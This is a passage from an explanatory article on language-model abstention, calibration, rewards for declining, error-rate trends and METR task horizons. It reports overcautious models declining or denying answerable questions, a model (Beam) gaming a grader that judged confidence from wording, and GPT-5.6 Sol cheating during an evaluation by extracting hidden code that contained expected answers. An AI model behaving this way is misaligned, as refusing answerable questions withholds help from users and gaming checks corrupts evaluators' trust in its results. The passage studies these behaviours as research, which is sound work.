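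DeclineCraft counts a reply that denies the premise as an error, because the model has no grounds for the denial. Its wiki pages are old, and the game may have added copper horse armor since they were written. A correction counts as an abstention when it is justified, as when the robot can see that there is no teddy bear on the bed. The instructions didn't mention that the game might have changed, and Thakur and colleagues haven't tested whether a reminder would make unfounded denials less common.

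Whether newer models do better depends on whether denials count as correct abstentions. When Thakur and colleagues counted them, the correlation with release month went from −0.16 to +0.47 and became significant (*p* = 0.01). Newer models were more likely to avoid answering the question as asked, but many did so by claiming that a real item did not exist. Counting denials raised the score of Cohere's Command A only from 70% to 72%, but raised that of the Qwen3.5 models from 35% to 74%.

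Benchmarks should score requests for clarification separately from refusals. If an owner asks what dose to give a dog without giving its weight, "I don't know" avoids a dangerous guess, but asking for the weight lets the owner get an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) grades the refusal and the clarification that follows it separately, which earlier abstention benchmarks were not designed to do.

A test also needs answerable questions to show whether a model declines too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions even though it had enough information to answer them, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. On DeclineCraft, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had the highest correct abstention rate, 88%, but attempted only 79% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning had a rate almost as high, 83%, but attempted 96% of them.

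## Can a model be trained to decline without losing right answers?

A single line in the prompt or a small change to the reward in training can make a model decline more often. Keeping the right answers is harder, because the model might have got some of the declined questions right. How many right answers the model keeps depends first on whether it can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones.

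### Can models tell what they know?

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models whether their own proposed answers were true, and found that larger models were better at judging this. Researchers still use the probability a model gives to "True" in this check as a confidence score. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after post-training.

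Moon found a similar change in four families of small open models whose developers had released each stage of post-training. Preference training, which steers a model toward responses judged better than others, raised the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 points on average and hardly changed their accuracy. But after Moon rescaled each model's confidence with a single adjustable number, the models were about as well calibrated as before preference training, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as it had before.

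Researchers often measure this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation 100%. When Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B check its own answers, the figure was 78% on TriviaQA and 65% on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The separate component they trained to judge the answers raised these figures to 85% and 79%.

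Such checks need a finished answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, looked for an earlier sign of whether an answer would be right. Kirin trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the first 48 tokens (short pieces of text) of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The test included only replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 76% at separating replies that would turn out right from those that would turn out wrong. The probabilities the model gave to its own words scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

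Part of that result may come from detecting hard questions. On 1,164 further questions, the word probabilities plus simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But the probe also worked when difficulty was equal. In 73 pairs of replies to the same question, one right and one wrong, it scored the right reply higher 74% of the time. Using the probe to withhold 30% of answers raised accuracy among the rest by 4.2 points. However, when the model answered the same question several times and those answers were checked for agreement, the early probe added no measurable benefit.

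### From a confidence score to a decision

A model can rank its answers well and still make poor decisions about which ones to give. Suppose it gives four answers confidence scores of 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, and only the first two are right. The ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 90% lets both wrong answers through. Someone has to find the useful cutoff for this model, which is about 97.5%. If a user types "answer only if you are at least 90% sure", the model also needs the separate skill of applying that number itself.

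Finding the cutoff requires questions with known answers. For OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Moon set a threshold of 75% and used labeled questions to convert the model's self-check into a probability. With 100 labeled questions, the resulting filter scored worse than never answering. With 200 it scored slightly better, and with 2,540 it scored only a little better than with 200.

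The cutoff also has to suit the questions that users will ask. Terven and colleagues used TriviaQA to convert their component's scores to probabilities. That may be why the component did worse on NQ-Open than never answering, even though it ranked those answers fairly well.

### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Moon's models responded far more to a line offering "I abstain" as a reply than to the threshold stated in the prompt. Without that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention from 24% to 19%, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more. In the worst case, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one for 40% of the questions.

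Poor estimates of the chance of being right could not explain all of this, because models largely ignored the threshold even when Moon supplied the estimate. In this test, the prompt showed a model its own answer, gave the chance that it was correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give the answer. A model that followed the rule would give that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule), the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46, but they hardly changed how often they declined real questions as the threshold rose.

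With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly, so declining had lost it about 155 right answers.

Commercial models respond more to the stated threshold, but not accurately. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested with open rubrics abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. GPT-4o abstained too often in a test by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), which Moon cites. It abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%, when it should have attempted every question it had more than a 10% chance of getting right.

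Moon then trained OLMo 3 to follow the stated threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%.

| Stated threshold | Used in training | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

The trained model answered fewer questions at the 30% threshold than at the 50% threshold, although a lower threshold should lead it to answer more. It also declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had an estimated chance above 75% of answering correctly. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 90%, so its caution depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

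Training on four thresholds instead of two corrected the order, so the model answered fewer questions at higher thresholds: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At 75%, it still scored no better than it would have by never answering. The original two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at 75%, a threshold not used in its training. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the method doesn't fail on every model the way it did on OLMo 3.

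### Abstaining because the prompt offers it

Since a single line in the prompt can have a large effect on whether a model abstains, an abstention may not always reflect doubt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller commercial models logic questions whose answers, either true or false, followed from the supplied statements. They then asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option.

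On average, right answers fell from 79% to 60% and wrong answers from about 21% to 6%, while the models chose "Unknown" 35% of the time. They chose a random word such as "Cerulean" almost as often when it replaced "Unknown", and in one reply the model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to questions with four ordinary options had little effect.

Ling and colleagues asked the declined questions again without the option to decline, and the models got about 66% right. Random guessing would get 50% right, so this is the score we would expect if the models could answer about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. Yet when the models were asked to explain why they had declined, their explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question was unanswerable.

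Ling and colleagues treat the effect as a bias, and the models clearly did decline questions they could answer. With the option to decline, they gave about 20 fewer right answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Users would be better off with the option if a wrong answer does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The effect appeared after instruction tuning, and it was stronger on harder questions and weaker in larger models.

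### A reward that pays for declining

Developers can also change the reward used in reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues used one that depends on the required confidence, τ:

- A right answer earns 1 − τ.
- A wrong answer earns −τ.
- Declining earns 0.

This is the scoring with penalties for wrong answers described earlier, on a different scale. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − τ on average, so answering helps the score only when *p* is greater than τ.

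With τ at 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85, so one error cancels almost six right answers. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, a 70% chance on each of another 30 and a 10% chance on each of the last 30.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 0 | −23 |
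| Answer only above 85% | 38 | 2 | 60 | +4 |

The second policy is the best under this reward, but it gives up 24 right answers to avoid 36 wrong ones. Of those 24, 21 come from the 30 questions with a 70% chance of a right answer. The model's estimates in this example are exact, but they are the same for all 30 questions, so they can't show which 21 answers are right. A strict threshold will therefore lose some right answers unless the model learns more or gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

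### What the reward achieved in practice

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with this reward on 504 trivia questions and tested it at two thresholds not used in training, 65% and 85%. The table shows average results per 100 TriviaQA questions, calculated from the published coverage and risk. "Declined" includes answers that a filter withheld.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average reward per question |
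|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 | −0.141 |
| Training with a fixed τ of 0.75 | 31.9 | 14.4 | 53.7 | −0.027 |
| Training with τ set to the stated threshold | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 | +0.009 |
| Filter using the model's own check | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | +0.024 |
| Filter using a trained component | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | +0.042 |

Training with a matched τ removed 28 wrong answers and 24 right ones per 100 questions. The trained component removed more wrong answers (about 30) and fewer right ones (about 19), and each of its training runs took roughly a third as long. But it had more training questions, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods in general.

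Matching τ to the stated threshold had no clear advantage over keeping it fixed. Matching gave a higher reward in two of three training runs and a lower one in the third, so chance could explain the difference. It also didn't teach the model to follow the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the model answered fell by only about 2 percentage points, much the same as in the model trained with a fixed τ.

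The trained component did apply a stricter threshold, and it lost right answers as a result. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% cut its wrong answers from 6.6 to 2.4 per 100 questions and its right answers from 34.3 to 18.5, so it lost almost four right answers for every error it avoided.

These figures probably overstate the errors, because the automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a listed wording. A reviewer checked 150 responses and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these barely changed the component's lead over the simpler filter on TriviaQA.

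### Why the model must already abstain sometimes

One weakness of the reward is that its threshold, τ, has a direct effect only when some of the replies to a question abstain. Terven and colleagues train the model on several replies to the same question and subtract the average reward of the other replies from each reply's own. If no reply abstains, changing τ moves every reward by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. For example, if five of eight replies are right and three are wrong, the right ones end up with +0.43 and the wrong ones with −0.71, whatever the value of τ.

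Suppose instead that four replies are right, two are wrong and two abstain, with τ at 0.85. Each right reply now gets +0.33, each abstention +0.16 and each wrong reply −0.81. The six replies that attempt an answer have a negative total, so training shifts the model toward abstaining on this question.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same problem with an equation. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters from the AI company Reflection, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company trained it. If a behavior appears in a share π of replies, its log odds (the logarithm of π divided by 1 − π) change at a rate proportional to

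*g* × π × (1 − π)

where *g* measures how much better the behavior scores than the alternatives. With the same *g*, a model that abstains in 30% of its replies would change about 21 times as fast as one that abstains in 1%.

### Knowledge-calibration training in Beam

Beam rarely abstained at first, so Reflection began by giving it examples. The questions in these examples came from documents in Beam's pretraining data. One question was which north Texas newspaperman invented "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). Reflection removed questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date, rested on a false premise or had no answer in the source document.

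To find out which answers the model knew, Reflection sampled 16 replies to each question from an earlier version of Beam at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If the replies to a question were mostly abstentions and the rest were wrong, Reflection used that question for examples of abstaining. If they were mostly right and the rest were abstentions, it used the question for examples of answering. About two thirds of the final examples were abstentions. Because the examples came from the model's own replies, they didn't teach it to state facts it had never learned.

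Reflection then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.5 from each of these gives the rewards that Terven and colleagues used, with τ set to 0.5. Reflection chose questions on which the model's replies earned different rewards and mixed them with its other training, where they made up about 3% of the total.

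An earlier reward had five levels and distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. Beam learned to exploit it because the grading program inferred confidence from wording. Reflection went back to three levels and counted a hedged guess as an abstention, reasoning that the model would then still give some tentative answers, which other tasks need.

As training went on, confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions the model had already known stayed roughly the same. Reflection shows the decline in a chart but doesn't state its size. The test of known facts is also small, with only 117 questions split into groups by how often the model had answered them correctly before this training. A threshold of 50% will inevitably lose some right answers on partly known facts. If the model gets a question right in 5 of 16 tries, always declining it avoids 11 errors and gives up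 5 right answers.

Reflection says the training changed which questions Beam answered but taught it no new facts. Beam's unremarkable net score of 10.8 on the public AA-Omniscience questions fits that account. Two larger open models, Inkling and GLM 5.3, scored 14.2 and 22.6.

The training also made Beam's abstentions more stable. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Afterward the figure was 12%. Because the trained model abstained more often, the 12% is a share of a larger group, so the number of these errors must have fallen less steeply than the percentages suggest. Reflection doesn't report how many of the abstentions became right answers at high effort, which would show how much the added reasoning helped.

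### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Beam's developers explained their method in detail, but Beam's results are modest compared with those of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Those two models made far fewer factual errors than most other leading models but left many questions unanswered. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not explain the improvement. It reports that a "hallucination" score fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra, but this score seems to measure misleading claims about what the model can do, not errors about facts.

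OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes that range from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Either could affect guessing. A reward like Beam's could have produced Astra's results, but so could better confidence signals or a filter outside the model. Any of these could also explain Argon's results, because its benchmark totals don't show how Google trained it.

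### Giving a less precise answer

A model that is unsure of an exact date may still know the year. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four open models to give the most precise answer they could support. They asked each model when and where famous people were born and died, repeating each question 20 times. If at least 16 replies agreed on a value, such as a year, they trained the model to give that value. If the replies agreed on nothing, they trained it to say "I don't know".

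They scored a correct answer by how much it narrowed down the possibilities, starting from a period of 1,000 years. An exact date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1, and declining scores 0. If a model has a 40% chance of naming the right day and a 95% chance of naming the right year, giving the exact date scores −0.20 on average, which is worse than declining, but giving only the year scores +0.46, which is better.

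The table shows results before and after training, with scores multiplied by 100. Ellinger and Groh counted a correct but less precise answer as right.

| Model | Dates, accuracy | Dates, score | Places, accuracy | Places, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% → 56% | −74 → 3 | 31% → 48% | −34 → 10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −24 → 30 | 44% → 32% | −12 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% → 70% | 20 → 38 | 40% → 65% | −19 → 12 |
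| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −3 → 16 | 59% → 61% | 19 → 17 |

Accuracy rose in seven of the eight cases. On questions about places, Ministral gave 12 fewer right answers per 100 but still scored higher, most likely because it also gave fewer wrong ones. Gemma, the largest model, gained least. On dates, shortening each of its answers to just the year would have scored 30, almost twice what the training achieved.

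On other kinds of questions, such as who wrote a book, the training also created new errors. Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but on about 39% of the questions it gave a wrong answer where the untrained model had abstained. Ellinger and Groh suspect that these errors came from their rule for choosing training answers, which accepted any answer that 16 of 20 replies agreed on. The rule allows some disagreement, and a model can also repeat the same false answer every time.

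The other three models gave better answers than before more often than worse ones, but this comparison ranks any correct answer, however uninformative, above an abstention. A stock reply such as "an author" would have ranked higher more often than lower against each of the four models.

Tests may not reward the method either. If a question asked for an exact date, AA-Omniscience would grade a correct year as a partial answer, so a model that gave only the year would look no more accurate than if it had declined.

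### Looking the answer up

Web search can help a model correctly answer questions it would otherwise decline, even when it never learned the facts. But search can also return a plausible page about the wrong thing. If a model declines 40 questions without search, and search then finds the right page for 30 of them, a misleading page for 6 and nothing for 4, the model may give 30 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones.

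Newer models make better use of search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FACTS Search, which tests answering questions with a search tool, and 35% lower on FACTS Parametric, which tests answering them without one. These figures compare two models, so they don't show how much search reduces either model's errors.

The DeclineCraft experiments came closer to isolating that effect, although they used a fixed set of wiki pages instead of the open web. Giving models passages made them much better at declining unanswerable questions. Letting them search for more passages undid part of that gain and didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

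## What would further scaling do to the error rate?

On a fixed set of questions that all have answers, errors must eventually fall if scaling keeps raising accuracy. A question answered correctly can't also be an error, so

error rate ≤ 1 − accuracy

A model with 60% accuracy can be wrong on at most 40% of the questions, and a model with 95% accuracy on at most 5%. Within this limit, the error rate can still rise for a while as accuracy improves. For example, a model could go from 20% accuracy and 10% errors to 60% accuracy and 35% errors. If its accuracy then reached 80%, its error rate would have to fall to 20% or less.

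If a share *u* of the questions have no answer, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *u*, and errors on that share can persist at any scale. For example, if 10 of 100 questions rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail, a model that knew every relevant fact would get 90 right. If it also tried to answer the other ten, its error rate would be 10% and its conditional error rate 100%. If it recognized the problem in six of the ten, roughly the rate at which commercial models of late 2025 caught false premises, its error rate would be 4%.

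Mistakes in the answer key also limit how low the measured error rate can go. The SimpleQA paper estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are flawed, so even a model that knew everything could appear to be wrong on up to about 3% of them, and progress below that level would be hard to see.

### Three projections to 80% accuracy

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong, and declines the other 20%. Its conditional error rate is 50%, because it answers half of the questions it doesn't get right. If scaling raises its accuracy to 80%, the share of questions it doesn't get right falls from 40% to 20%. The table shows three hypothetical results.

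| Case | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Conditional error rate stays at 50% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Conditional error rate rises to 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Conditional error rate falls to 10% | 80% | 2% | 18% | 98% |

Even in the worst case, the model makes no more errors than it did at the start, and each answer is more likely to be right. Recent models have had conditional error rates from 4% to more than 90%, so all of these cases are plausible.

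Comparing only the first and last models can miss changes in between. If the model had stopped declining to answer by the time it reached 70% accuracy, it would be wrong on 30% of the questions. The error rate would then go from 20% to 30% and back to 20%, but a chart with only the first and last models would show no change.

Getting to 80% could take a lot of scaling. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by about 19 points as model size increased a hundredfold. At that pace, another 20 points would take more than 100 times as many parameters. Commercial models have improved much faster, but it is unknown how much of their gain came from scale.

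### Harder questions and more of them

People may ask harder questions as models improve. Someone who finds that a chatbot handles simple tax questions well may start asking about trusts and foreign income. The error rate that users see can then rise even though the model has improved on every type of question.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on everyday questions | 5% | 3% |
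| Error rate on specialist questions | 40% | 30% |
| Specialist share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 16.5% |

In this invented example, the new model has a lower error rate on both types of question, but people now ask it many more specialist questions. With the old mix of questions, its overall error rate would have been 8.4%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A company that tracked only the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

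There is some evidence that the mix of tasks OpenAI's researchers give coding agents is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, the share of real research tasks these agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But OpenAI warned that staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

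Such a change could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If monitoring made up 80% of a team's requests and this kind of coding made up the rest, about 68% would succeed. If the coding share rose from 20% to 60%, the success rate would drop to about 47% with the same agents. OpenAI's success rates went up anyway, so if its staff did move on to harder work, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

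Growth in use also adds errors. The same Russian article reports that agents' daily working time per OpenAI researcher grew about elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. With that much growth, the error rate has to fall by more than 90% before the total number of errors goes down.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a different reason that benchmarks get harder. Once models learn to ace a test, researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable, which leaves no long-term trend line. Artificial Analysis dropped the easiest AA-Omniscience questions because models had already solved them. Removing questions that a model got right raises its error rate but not its conditional error rate. If a benchmark drops 30 questions that the starting model in the projections above got right, 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones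 and 20 abstentions remain. The model's error rate rises from 20% to 29%, while its conditional error rate stays at 50%.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids part of this problem by measuring each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

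The 50% horizon has grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists it as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, but an 80% horizon of only about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

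These numbers are rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours with those tasks unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is its latest update. Citing The Information, the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

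Marcus objects that succeeding half the time has little to do with reliability. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons, the lengths of task that models complete at those success rates, have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, failures on a task of any fixed length become rarer as models improve.

The figures for Mythos Preview show how this works. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon. Going from 16 hours to 4 divides the length by four and multiplies the odds by four. On METR's type of curve, the odds are therefore the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task, which gives

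chance of failure = task length / (task length + 50% horizon)

As a model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it fails half the time) grows from one hour to four and then sixteen, its chance of failing a one-hour task falls from 50% to 20% and then 6%. But someone who always assigns tasks as long as the current 50% horizon will still see half of them fail, however good the models get.

The same formula would put the 99% horizon of Mythos Preview at about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve is also questionable at that length, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks became barely harder for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. The true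 99% horizon could therefore be well above or below 10 minutes.

Data from work inside AI companies gives much shorter horizons. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes from Google's data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. That adjustment is a judgment call, but METR's tests include only clear, solvable tasks, whereas real requests include some that no agent can complete.

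### Failing a task and declining a question

A model given an impossible task should say so, just as it should decline a question with no answer. Measures of task success, like right-or-wrong benchmarks, give it no credit for that. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, models in METR's original study failed only by submitting wrong answers.

A time horizon is therefore closer to accuracy than to the error rate. It shows that newer models can do harder work, but not how often they would decline a task they couldn't do if they had that option. Agents can also test a program and fix it before submitting, while a person who asks for the date of a court ruling usually gets one answer and no sign of whether it is right. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges very few of its tasks penalize mistakes along the way.

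According to METR's page, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Comparing several attempts might reveal errors on the tasks with mixed results. It would help less on the tasks GPT-5 always fails, especially if it fails the same way every time.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

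In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability as well as success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors.

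Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing. They combined the results into a reliability score that gave equal weight to consistency between attempts, robustness to rewording and tool failures, and how well stated confidence predicted success.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent.

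The formula for consistency may explain part of that. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for the task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts or succeeds on all five scores 1, while one that succeeds on three scores 0.04. As an agent learns to do a task, its score can therefore fall before it rises, much as partial knowledge can add errors before removing them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another explanation, that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from one attempt to the next.

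The confidence results matter most for abstention, because choosing which tasks to hand back depends on how well a model's confidence separates successes from failures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. This separation generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

These results cover two benchmarks, with one agent setup each. The study shows whether agents had a signal they could use to abstain, but the agents never had to choose between acting and declining, so we don't know whether they would have used it. The study also compares models by release date and type, so it can't isolate the effect of scale.

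General measures of capability don't reliably predict the error rate either. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have almost the same score on that index (150.0 and 149.6), but on AA-Omniscience GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of questions and GPT-5.1 on 32%.

### The data a forecaster needs

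A trend study that could isolate the effect of scale would need everything in the table below.

| Data | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A fixed, private set of questions | Developers train on the questions, or the set gets harder as its makers drop solved ones |
| Counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | A gain in accuracy hides a rise in errors |
| The same grader for every response | A change of grader looks like a change in the models |
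| Results at several abstention thresholds | A more cautious model looks like a more knowledgeable one |
| Separate results for each level of difficulty | Gains on easy questions hide losses on hard ones |
| A constant share of unanswerable questions | The highest possible accuracy changes between tests |
| Models that differ in scale but not in post-training | Size and training choices change together |

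Keeping the grader constant also means keeping its rules constant. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Researchers should also save every response, so that if a company withdraws the grading model, they can regrade the old responses with its replacement. They may not be able to run the old models again. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it made new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

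The questions should vary enough in difficulty that the weakest model gets some right and the strongest gets some wrong. Researchers should set the difficulty levels in advance, using a measure such as the number of documents that mention a fact, not the mistakes of one of the tested models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agent rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge, so even careful researchers should check their results on a second sample.

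Researchers could test several thresholds by telling models that a wrong answer loses zero, one, three or nine points. Models often follow such instructions poorly, so researchers should also run each model a second time, requiring it to answer every question, and use that run to draw its full risk-coverage curve.

The study also needs many questions. When two models are each wrong on about 20% of 3,000 questions, the difference between their error rates has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With five difficulty levels of 600 questions each, the margin within a level is about 4.5 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows these margins, but the study would still need several thousand questions per level to detect small changes at each one.

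### Scale or training choice?

The hardest requirement is to give models of different sizes the same post-training. The researchers should test which questions each model can answer, then apply the same rule to those results to choose each model's training examples. Using identical examples for every model would cause a problem. Suppose the examples train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions that a small model can't answer. A large model may be able to answer many of those questions, so the same examples would train it to withhold correct answers.

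Researchers could pretrain models of four sizes and post-train each size in two ways, one with a right-or-wrong reward and the other with half credit for abstaining. Repeating each post-training three times, to allow for chance differences, would take 24 runs. The table gives invented error rates for the smallest and largest models under three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Right-or-wrong reward | Half credit for abstaining |
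|---|---|---|
| Scale has most of the effect | 30% → 15% | 28% → 14% |
| Training choice has most of the effect | 30% → 29% | 12% → 11% |
| The effect of scale depends on the reward | 25% → 32% | 15% → 6% |

An error rate that consistently rose or consistently fell as models grew, under both rewards and at most levels of difficulty, would be evidence of a scale effect. The curves would help explain it. If larger models have lower risk at equal coverage but are no better at ranking their answers, they make fewer errors because they know more. Fewer errors on unanswerable questions would instead suggest that larger models are better at recognizing such questions, as long as they don't also decline more of the answerable ones.

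A large gap in error rate between the two rewards at every model size, with little change from one size to the next, would be evidence that the training choice affects the error rate. If the two versions of a model also lie on nearly the same risk-coverage curve, the reward has mainly changed how often the model answers, and a different threshold for answering could undo most of the difference.

If the effect of scale depends on the reward, a single trend line can't predict the error rate. In the last row of the table, larger models make more errors with one reward and fewer with the other, so a forecaster would also have to predict which reward developers will use. Zhou and colleagues' pairs of raw and post-trained BLOOM models are the closest to a test of this. But they compare instruction tuning with no post-training, so they can't show how two different rewards would affect a current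 model as it grows.
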